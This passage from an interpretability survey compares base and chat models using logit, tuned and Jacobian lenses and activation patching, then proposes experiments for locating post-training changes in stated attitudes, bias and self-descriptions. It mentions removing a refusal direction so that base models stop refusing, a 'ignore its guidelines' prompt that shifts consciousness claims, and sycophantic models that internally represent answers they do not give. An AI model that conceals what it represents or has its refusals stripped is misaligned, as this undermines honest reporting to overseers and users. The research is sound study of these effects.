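| Qwen3-0.6B base | 0.594 | 0.708 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3-0.6B chat | 0.510 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 0.573 | 0.688 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.2-1B chat | 0.510 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| Gemma-4 E4B base | 0.562 | 0.604 | 0.604 |
| Gemma-4 E4B chat | 0.469 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

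This lens comparison of matched base and chat models gives the best layer's accuracy but no separation depth. Lens accuracy fell after post-training in all three pairs, by two, five and one out of 48 items. Taking the best of many layers also biases every lens and probe value upwards. The lens formula has no final normalization. Leaving out the division by the rms doesn't change which noun scores higher, but leaving out $\gamma$ can.

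Lu and colleagues got their result on depth by patching states at the two nouns and the verb from one sentence into another. They measured the effect as how much more often a patch corrected a wrong answer when the model had answered correctly on the donor sentence than when it had not. For questions about sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", the effect in the Qwen3-0.6B base model was largest at layers 18 to 20 (+0.21), and the best probe was at layer 18. In the chat model, the best probe was at layer 16, but the patching effect was slightly negative at layer 20 and peaked only at layer 26 of 28 (+0.37). They conclude that instruction tuning moved the usable form of the information about ten layers up. Adding the probe's direction to the states never changed an answer, which supports their view that the probe detects something other than the information the model uses to produce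 its output.

The shift is interesting but rests on little data:

- They started each sweep at the layer with the best probe, so they couldn't have found an earlier peak. In the base model, the maximum is right at the edge of the tested range.
- The base model had answered 17 of the 24 relevant questions correctly, which left only seven to correct.
- The probe may have learned the verbs. All eight German sentences of the "promised" type use the same verb, for instance. When Lu and colleagues tested the probes on verbs missing from the training set, accuracy on these sentences dropped by at least 0.3 in all six smaller models, including both versions of Qwen3-0.6B.

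Only the probe for the chat version of Qwen3-14B passed the verb test. In that model, the best probe is at layer 17 and the patching peak is at layer 27, the same ten-layer distance, but the study has no base version of the model to compare.

The two studies are compatible. A probe can pick up anything that correlates with the right answer, patching requires a state that the upper layers can use, and the lens requires an almost finished answer. When all three work, the probe should respond first, then patching, then the lens.

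### The tuned lens and the J-lens

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at layer 10 as at layer 32. Two refinements drop this assumption by inserting a matrix for each layer.

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023. It learns an adjustment for each layer, $A_k z_k + b_k$, that makes the lens's prediction match the model's final output as closely as possible. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, object that this training rewards any correlation with the output. On prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, they found that the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of that step.

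The tuned lens has a serious drawback for comparing two models. Suppose that the states at layer 10 are identical and encode only that the question is political, and that the chat model usually answers "No" to political questions. A tuned lens trained on the chat model can learn to map that information to "No". One trained on the base model won't, so the two curves will separate at layer 10 even though the states are the same.

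Gurnee and colleagues instead calculate their matrix from the effect that a state has on the layers above it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the derivative of the final state $z_L$ at position $t'$ with respect to the state after layer $k$ at position $t$:

$$J_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial z_{L,t'}}{\partial z_{k,t}}\right], \qquad P_k = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_k z_k)\big).$$

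The average runs over all positions $t$, all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. The result is a list of words that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. Setting $J_k$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers. Below those layers, the J-lens yields readable words where the logit lens often doesn't, except in roughly the first third of the network, where neither is much use.

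In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) applied both lenses to the same states. They asked chat models for facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, while scripted peers all answered Rome and nobody mentioned Spain. When Qwen3.5-4B gave the peers' answer, the J-lens still ranked the unmentioned country or city among its top 100 words far more often than a control word (a difference of 0.85, averaged over the chosen layers). With the logit lens, the difference was 0.06. For the chat version of Gemma-4 E4B, the difference was 0.24 with the J-lens and 0.05 with the logit lens.

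Some of this contrast comes from the cutoff at 100. When Ni and Zou compared ranks directly, the logit lens also placed the right word above the control in Gemma, slightly better than the J-lens did. The state may therefore contain some information about a word even when that word is missing from the top of a lens's list.

The J-lens doesn't solve the problem of pointers. A pointer to "the option the user named" favours different words in different prompts, so its effect should largely cancel when the J-lens averages over prompts. Patching avoids this problem because it runs the upper layers on the specific prompt being tested.

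#### Moving a lens from the base model to the chat model

Both refinements make it harder to choose between a shared readout and separate ones, because every layer now has a matrix in addition to the output step. The matrix $J_k$ also depends on the weights above layer $k$, so if each model has its own J-lens, the curves can separate at layer 10 because of a change that post-training made at layer 25.

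Using one lens for both models can also make the comparison misleading. Ni and Zou read the chat version of Gemma with a J-lens fitted on the base model and with one fitted on the chat model. The measure for agents that had given in was 0.105 with the first and 0.237 with the second. The two lenses may have used different texts for the average, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. But a researcher who read both models with the base model's lens could easily underestimate what the chat model represents and mistake this for an effect of post-training. As with the output matrix, it is safest to read both models with both lenses.

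### What the J-lens shows about post-training

Gurnee and colleagues compared one of Anthropic's Claude models with its base version. In one prompt, the user reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain is gone. Well before the end of the user's message, 58% of the way through the layers, the post-trained model's top words included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, they included "safe". The base model's top words were ones like "pain" and "feels" for both doses. Yet the two models gave similar replies in these examples. The base model usually represented this kind of reaction only once the assistant's turn had begun.

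In another test, the prompt told both models to copy a sentence without thinking of a particular thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied the sentence perfectly every time. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five of the J-lens in 93% of trials with the post-trained model and 17% with the base model. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as the model registering its failure to avoid the thought, but they haven't shown that this failure causes the words to appear.

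When comparing answers, it is worth applying the logit lens at the words of the question as well as at the last position. The difference in the Tylenol example would not have shown up at the last position alone. Two models can also differ clearly under the lens while producing the same text, so a separation in the middle layers isn't evidence that they behave differently.

It is hard to say how general these findings are. The bereavement prompts showed the same pattern as the Tylenol example, but there were only nine of them, and the researchers chose which words to look for. The study reports readings at selected layers and doesn't identify the depth at which the two models diverge. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the same checkpoints because Anthropic hasn't released the weights of its Claude models.

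### When the lens and patching disagree

A patching sweep can cover all positions, while a lens at the last position reads only that one. In OLMo 2, most of the improvement in judging negated statements was in the states at the statement's own words after layer 12, and a lens at the last position can't show it until attention has moved it there. An early patching effect with a late separation of the lens curves is therefore expected in many cases, and isn't by itself evidence of a hidden signal like the one in the sycophancy study. Testing for one requires patching the last position alone, as Chen and colleagues did. If the effect still begins well before the lens curves separate, the last position holds relevant information that isn't yet an answer.

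Both methods can also point to the late layers. In Rana's experiment, the lens curves for obeyed and disobeyed prohibitions separated in layers 22 to 27. Patching in states from the prompt without the prohibition had an effect at layers 20 to 27 but not in the early layers.

The table applies when the chat model is the donor, the base model is the recipient, and both methods use the same fixed boundary between "early" and "late".

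| | Early patching onset | Late patching onset |
|---|---|---|
| **Early lens separation** | The chat model's lower layers already favour the new answer in the form of output words, and the base model's upper layers pass it on. Repeat the lens with a shared output step to confirm. | The new answer appears early, but the base model's upper layers ignore or reverse it, so the behaviour also needs changed upper layers. Alternatively, the separation comes from different output matrices or separately fitted lenses. |
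| **Late lens separation** | The lower layers supply something that isn't yet an answer, such as a different reading of the question or a pointer to an option, and the base model's upper layers can turn it into the new answer. The change may also still be at earlier words of the prompt. | The behaviour needs changed upper layers. They may work on the base model's states or only on the chat model's, which the four-cell test can distinguish. |

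## Locating a change in a stated attitude

A stated attitude, the position a model gives when asked directly, is harder to trace than a judgment about authorship or a negated fact, because it has no right answer. It can also conflict with the model's other behavior. A chat model may reject a stereotype whenever someone asks about it, then reproduce it in a task where no one does. Its direct answer differs from the base model's, and the problem is to find what post-training altered to change it.

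### Direct and indirect measures

Psychologists see the same conflict in people. They measure explicit bias by self-report, usually with a Likert scale on which people rate how much they agree with a statement. They measure implicit bias with the Implicit Association Test, which records how quickly people pair words. If someone pairs male names with career words faster than they pair female names with career words, psychologists treat this as an implicit association, whatever the person says about women and careers. The two measures often give conflicting results on race and gender.

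Language models have no comparable reaction times, so researchers look at which words a model pairs. "Implicit" then means only that the task is indirect, not that the model has an unconscious attitude.

Sun, Mao and colleagues wrote 9,232 prompts in matched direct and indirect versions for *Aligned but Blind* (2025). An indirect prompt lists two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and tells the model to write "black" or "white" after each. The direct version asks how far the model agrees that one of those two words, "black" or "white", is more related to the grenade. Other prompts use guilt and negative traits instead of weapons.

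| Llama 3 70B | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: agrees with the biased association | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

On the indirect task, a model without a preference would score 50%, so post-training made the association much stronger while nearly removing it from the direct answers. The base model's 49.6% is harder to interpret because a model that agreed and disagreed at random would score about the same. Part of the fall may therefore come from the chat model learning to use the scale.

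Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, found that alignment left implicit bias largely unchanged. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.2 1B and 3B with DPO on a public harmlessness dataset and tested them every 100 steps. Agreement with stereotyped statements fell almost to zero, while the indirect measure of implicit bias stayed within a fixed range throughout.

The studies differ in model size, training (Meta's full post-training versus one DPO stage with low-rank adapters) and the stereotypes they cover. They also differ in wording, which may explain much of the conflict on race. Zhao and colleagues used names that suggest a race. When Sun, Mao and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with such names, the chat model's indirect bias was only 38.5%. When they instead told the model to treat "black" and "white" purely as colours, it was 93.6%, about the same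 as without the instruction. The increase may therefore be specific to those two ambiguous words.

Chance levels differ too. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, the model fills two blanks from a list of ten names, five from each group. By our calculation, random picks would count as stereotyped 28% of the time, or 50% if the model always took one name from each group but otherwise chose at random. Six large chat models scored 0.27 to 0.46 on race, which is therefore weak evidence of an association. Their scores of 0.73 to 1.00 on gender and occupation are much stronger evidence.

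Explicit and implicit scores may differ even without post-training. Zhao and colleagues report an explicit score of 0.03 and an implicit score of about 0.72 for the largest base model, Llama 3.1 405B. The chat version averages 0.21 on the explicit measure and 0.68 on the implicit one over the six stereotypes. Researchers therefore need to run both measures on the base model before attributing such a gap to post-training.

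### Three explanations and the patterns they predict

Suppose that a chat model has dropped a view that its base model expressed. There are at least three ways this could have happened.

- The chat model represents the topic differently. For example, it may take "black" in a word list as a colour where the base model took it as a race.
- The chat model represents the topic as before but reads the representation out differently when a question asks for its position.
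- The answer format or the assistant persona has shifted. The chat model may disagree more often in general, or answer as a cautious assistant whatever the topic.

In a prompt that runs from an instruction to the topic, then the question and the answer cue, these explanations predict different results.

If the representation changed, copying the chat model's states at the topic words into the base model should shift the base model's direct answer toward the chat model's, and copying in the other direction should do the reverse. The effect should grow over the layers that form the new representation and fade once the question and cue tokens have attended to it. Results on indirect tasks that use the same words are likely to change too.

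If only the readout changed, patching the chat model's activations at the topic words into the base model should have little effect on the base model's answer, even when every layer is patched at once. The change would appear when patching the question and the cue, usually from the middle layers on, and only for topics that post-training affected.

A change of format or persona should be present at tokens that are the same for every topic, such as the system prompt, the chat template or the instruction. A patch at tokens before the topic can only transfer something general. States after the topic mix general and specific information. To isolate the general part at positions $P$, the experimenter can take $n$ unrelated questions $x_i$ in the same format and add the average difference between the models to the recipient's own states:

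$$Z^R_k(x)[P] \leftarrow Z^R_k(x)[P] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Z^D_k(x_i)[P] - Z^R_k(x_i)[P]\big).$$

This patch leaves the recipient's information about the topic in place. If it moves the answer about as much as the ordinary patch does, the change isn't about the topic.

| Chat states into the base model | Representation | Readout | Format or persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens before the topic | Little effect | Little effect | Moves the answer, often on other topics too |
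| Topic words | Moves the answer in the lower or middle layers | Little effect | Little effect |
| Question and cue | Moves it once they have read the topic | Moves it from the middle layers on | Moves it |
| Average difference from unrelated questions | Little effect | Little effect | Most of the ordinary patch's effect |

The explanations can overlap. A persona set in the system prompt can change how the model represents the topic, unless the prompt starts with the topic. Depth alone can't distinguish a persona change from a readout change. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* found that steering towards a "compliant" persona suppressed refusals through the late layers. Adding the refusal signal back in those layers restored the refusals, but adding it earlier didn't.

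### Does the chat model read "black" as a colour?

Sun, Mao and colleagues favour the first explanation. They think the chat model treats "black" and "white" in an ambiguous list as colours, so the words don't trigger its safeguards for questions about race. Their evidence comes mostly from patching in the 8B versions of Llama 3.

They asked each model, "What does something refer to? Choose one: race or color." At layer 2, they replaced the state at "something" with the same model's state at "black" or "white" in an association prompt, taking that state from each layer in turn. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race", averaged over the source layers.

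| Source of the state | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" or "white", no explanation | −0.022 | +0.188 |
| The same words, described as colours | −0.022 | +0.189 |
| Names that suggest a race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

In the chat model, the unexplained words behave almost exactly like colours and very differently from names. Sun, Mao and colleagues conclude from the base model's near-zero scores that it represents both meanings. But the base model's score hardly moves even when the prompt specifies that the words are colours, or when names make race unambiguous. The base model may be unable to answer this question from a patched state, in which case its score of −0.022 is not evidence of what it represents.

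The experiment compares a base model with a chat model, but each model interprets only its own states, so the state and the model interpreting it change together. Separating the two would require inserting the base model's state at "black" into the chat model's question. A score near +0.19 would mean that the chat model also interprets the base model's state as a colour, which would count against the explanation that the representation changed. A score near zero or below would support that explanation, provided the pair of models passes the compatibility checks.

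A second problem is that the 8B chat model still showed 61.1% bias on direct questions, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. The patched model therefore doesn't show the low explicit bias that the mechanism is supposed to explain.

The interventions are more convincing. Sun, Mao and colleagues copied the states at "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the association prompts, which lowered the 8B chat model's indirect bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacing states worked best in early layers and did almost nothing after layer 18. Representing the words as racial terms is thus enough to remove part of the bias. The small effect in late layers is weaker evidence about where the meaning matters, because information from the original words has already reached later tokens by then.

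Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that use the words to mean races lowered the bias further, to 42.4%, and also lowered explicit bias. However, the training answers discuss discrimination at work and in leadership, so they may have taught the model to be cautious about race as well as to read the two words as races.

### Refusals that were there before chat training

The readout explanation assumes that the base model already has what it needs for the new answer. For refusals, this is partly true. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of these and the chat models 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests.

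A refusal direction is the average difference between a model's states on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this direction to the base models raised their refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, whether the direction came from the base or the chat model. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, removing the direction nearly eliminated the base model's refusals. Chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these two base models already used.

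Both models were trained after ChatGPT's release, so their pretraining data may have contained its refusals. LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predate ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests, but removing the direction didn't work in the base model. The base model's refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version lectured the user. Kissane and colleagues note that LLaMA 1 is also less capable, which could explain the difference.

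Studies of other behaviours provide similar evidence. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning acted as a thin wrapper around existing abilities, and one in which DPO bypassed a pretrained ability without removing it. These results make a changed readout plausible for attitudes too, but they don't test it, because refusing a request differs from taking a position, and adding one averaged direction transfers much less than patching in a full state.

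Another observation about refusals supports the persona explanation instead. A contributor to the post reports in the comments that Pythia 12B, a base model trained on an older corpus, refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt opened with a sentence about a curious user and a polite AI assistant, the model refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand. Telling a base model which character is speaking can therefore produce much of what looks like learned refusal.

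### Self-descriptions that depend on the template

The best support for the persona explanation comes from what models say about themselves. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight pairs of base and chat models on prompts such as "What does it feel like to be you?" A disclaimer here is a statement like "I'm just a language model".

| | Base, plain text | Chat, plain text | Chat, template |
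|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaims feelings or abilities | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims feelings or experiences | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Of the 41-point difference between the first and last columns for disclaimers, 24 points come from the changed weights and 17 from the template. Claims of experience, however, are more common in the chat models than in the base models on plain text, and the template almost removes them. Someone patching on plain text would therefore be looking for the source of an increase in these claims, even though they decrease in normal use.

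Maczan also found a direction in the middle layer that could replace the template. Adding it to three chat models on plain text raised disclaimers to at least the level the template produces. In Qwen, though, adding a random direction of the same length lowered disclaimers by 25 points, so the control worked in only two of the three models.

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) followed forty items through the training of OLMo 2 1B and searched the training text for their wording. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurred about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close substitute for the pretraining corpus and roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times in the SFT data. Most of the trained self-description disappeared when the chat models ran without their template.

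The final model's answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. The prompt "Are you conscious?" produced 23 denials in 25 samples. A prompt demanding one word and no hedging produced 15 denials and 9 claims to be conscious. A prompt telling the model to ignore its guidelines produced 19 such claims, compared with only 3 from the SFT checkpoint, so the effect of a framing can also change between training stages.

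The Assistant persona may also draw on human roles that the base model learned in pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded chat models playing 275 roles and took the average difference between the models' default states and their states in these roles. Steering base models along this direction made helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches more likely and spiritual ones less likely.

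One mechanism is unlikely to cover all self-descriptions. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) gave a questionnaire to 67 models before and after post-training. Post-training made almost all of them describe themselves more warmly. On a second dimension, what the model attributes to itself, post-training's average effect was near zero, but it suppressed these answers in larger models (from 0.47 to 0.08 in one 35B model). An experiment on self-description should analyse the two kinds of item separately.

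### Which stage changed the attitude

*Value Drifts* measured stances in free text by generating five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics and having GPT-4o classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. SFT of Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, barely changed the probability of a neutral stance but raised that of a supporting one by 0.15.

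The paper suggests that WildChat teaches neutrality because it contains GPT-3.5's evasive answers, which would be a change of format or persona. The rise in support after training on Alpaca could be a change of content. An onset layer for the effect of SFT on attitudes would therefore mix different kinds of change.

Preference optimization sometimes changed stances. On climate change, two of the three methods in the study raised support by 0.20 and 0.27, while DPO raised it by 0.01. The best pair of checkpoints to patch can therefore differ between topics.

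Controlled training shows cause and effect more clearly. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. It trained base models on mixtures in which 0 to 100% of the answers came from one group. On questions in the training data, the models became more one-sided than the data. On other questions, they shifted in the same direction, but less. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture removed an existing preference, whereas DPO on balanced data left it nearly intact.

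Models that learned the same survey preference in different ways could also differ in how stable that preference was. In two-stage training, an intervention called Override flipped 10% of answers in models that were neutral after the first stage and Republican after the second, but 2% in models that were Republican after both.

These models are useful for testing the patching method. Two copies of a base model trained on opposite mixtures produce different opinions but have learned the same answer format, so a change of format can't explain the difference. A researcher could check whether the method finds a topic-specific change in these copies before using it on a chat model whose training is less well known.

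### An experiment that nobody seems to have published

No preprint appears to report an experiment that copies a chat model's states into its base model and scores opinions, values or self-descriptions. Somebody may have tried it in a blog post or unpublished work. The nearest cases each lack one part:

- *Alignment is Localized* exchanges the states of a base and a chat model, but scores preferred and rejected replies.
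- Laubrock exchanges them by layer and position, but on judgments of authorship and truth.
- Loos and Eberle exchange stored prompt states that carry dispositions such as sycophancy, but between a chat model and its narrow fine-tunes.
- *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) patches political stances, but within one model.
- Lu, Gallagher and colleagues change how base models describe themselves, but by steering.

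The missing experiment could run as follows.

1. Score the attitude at every available checkpoint, on plain text and in the template.
2. Write each direct item as a pair of statements with opposite content, so that agreement with one expresses the same view as disagreement with the other. Personality tests do this too. In the IPIP-NEO, the 300-item inventory used in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), some of the items count in reverse.
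3. Add an indirect item that uses the same topic words but doesn't ask for a position.
4. Add a control attitude on which the two models already give similar answers in the same format.
5. Patch in both directions at each layer, separately for the instruction, the topic, the question, the cue and any template tokens. Patch the topic at all layers up to a given depth as well, and add the average difference from unrelated questions.
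6. Repeat everything with several wordings and both orders of the options, and resample topics and wordings together for the intervals.

With $f$ as the log-odds of "Agree" over "Disagree" for the first statement and $r$ for the reversed one, the pair gives two scores:

$$\text{content} = \frac{f - r}{2}, \qquad \text{agreement bias} = \frac{f + r}{2}.$$

The reversed statement shouldn't rely on the word "not", or the item would mix the change in attitude with SFT's repair of negated statements.

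The control attitude matters because models' answers to different questionnaires are strongly related. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that one component explained 47.1% of the variance in 45 questionnaire scores. A patch that changes the target attitude may be changing this general component, which would probably change the control attitude too.

Prompts for comparing base and chat models also need care with pronouns. Chen and colleagues used phrasing without pronouns for the base model and ran the chat model on the same phrasing as a matched condition. Opinion items can likewise be written as impersonal statements, but questions that ask a model to describe itself can't avoid referring to the speaker. Šekrst found that only 0.8% of the OLMo 2 base model's continuations of a plain question spoke in the first person as an AI. A patch that changes the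 answer to "Are you conscious?" may therefore have changed which speaker the model is writing as, rather than that speaker's stated attitude.

### One item worked through

The numbers here are invented. The topic is giving sixteen-year-olds the vote, and each prompt consists of an instruction, a statement, the question "Agree or disagree?" and a cue. In the indirect item, the model completes a description of a sixteen-year-old voter with "informed" or "naive".

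| Log-odds before patching | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| "Sixteen-year-olds should be allowed to vote." | +0.90 | −1.90 |
| "Only adults should be allowed to vote." | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| Content | +0.40 | −1.20 |
| Agreement bias | +0.50 | −0.70 |
| Indirect: "informed" over "naive" | +0.80 | +0.70 |
| Control attitude (school uniforms), content | +0.30 | +0.25 |

The models differ by 2.80 on the first statement alone. Of this, 1.60 comes from a changed response to the content and 1.20 from a greater tendency to disagree with any statement. The indirect answer has barely changed, so the chat model's answers oppose votes for sixteen-year-olds but still describe such voters as informed.

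The next step is to copy chat states into the base model. The shares are transfer shares.

| Patch | Content | Share | Agreement bias | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, after layer 8 | +0.38 | 0.01 | −0.40 | 0.75 |
| Statement, at every layer | +0.32 | 0.05 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Question and cue, after layer 16 | −0.88 | 0.80 | −0.58 | 0.90 |
| Average difference at question and cue, after layer 16 | +0.24 | 0.10 | −0.52 | 0.85 |

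The tendency to disagree comes from something general, since the instruction carries most of it before the model has seen the statement, and an average over unrelated questions carries it too. As for the content of the attitude, the base model still gives nearly its old answer when given the chat model's states for the statement, so a changed readout is the best explanation. States at the question and cue transfer 80% of the change, while the average from unrelated questions transfers only 10%, so most of what the question and cue states carry is specific to this topic.

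The instruction patch moves the value for the first statement from +0.90 to −0.02, a third of the difference between the models. Without the reversed statement, the experimenter would have mistaken this shift for a third of the change in attitude.

Patching in the other direction should give a similar result. If the base model's states at the question and cue raise the chat model's content score from −1.20 to −0.10, the share is 1.10 / 1.60, or 0.69. The models' scores on the indirect item are too close for a meaningful share, but the raw score is still a useful check. If the patch at the statement lowered it from +0.80 to −0.50, the chat model's states would be disturbing the base model in a way not seen in either model unpatched. The four-cell test can then establish whether the chat model's upper layers would produce the new answer from the base model's earlier states.

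### Wording, and the attitude a model "really" holds

For attitudes, there is no $d'$ to show whether a patch has damaged the judgment. A content score that moves from +0.40 to −0.88 is closer to the chat model's answer but no better or worse, and a patch that damages the computation could produce the same score. The control attitude and the total probability of the permitted answers are therefore needed to detect such damage.

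The attitude also depends on the wording. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* found that rewording a political statement can shift a model's answer, and its patches suggest that middle to late states at the last position carry the shift. A chat model's change of attitude may well reach the same states. If rewording moves the content score by 1.0 and post-training moves it by 1.6, an onset measured with one wording is weak evidence about the topic in general. Every reported onset should therefore be accompanied by the spread across wordings.

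Even a clean and stable result wouldn't show which view the model "really" holds. The base model continues text by many different people, and its answer reflects whose writing the prompt resembles, so it isn't necessarily an original opinion that the chat model hides. If that answer can still be recovered from the chat model's states, this shows only that the base model's upper layers can turn those states into that answer.

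There is no more reason to treat the indirect answer as the true one than the direct answer. If Sun, Mao and colleagues are right, their chat model pairs "black" with "grenade" partly because it does not represent race when it processes the two words. The pairing can still harm people when the model sorts job applications, so the indirect score matters in its own right.

According to Šekrst, a self-description counts as evidence of an inner state only if it refers to the system that produces it and the state is among its causes. A denial installed by training fails the second condition, as does a trained affirmation. Showing that the denial arises at the answer cue after layer 16 would locate one of its causes inside the network, but it would take separate evidence to show whether that cause is connected to the state being denied.
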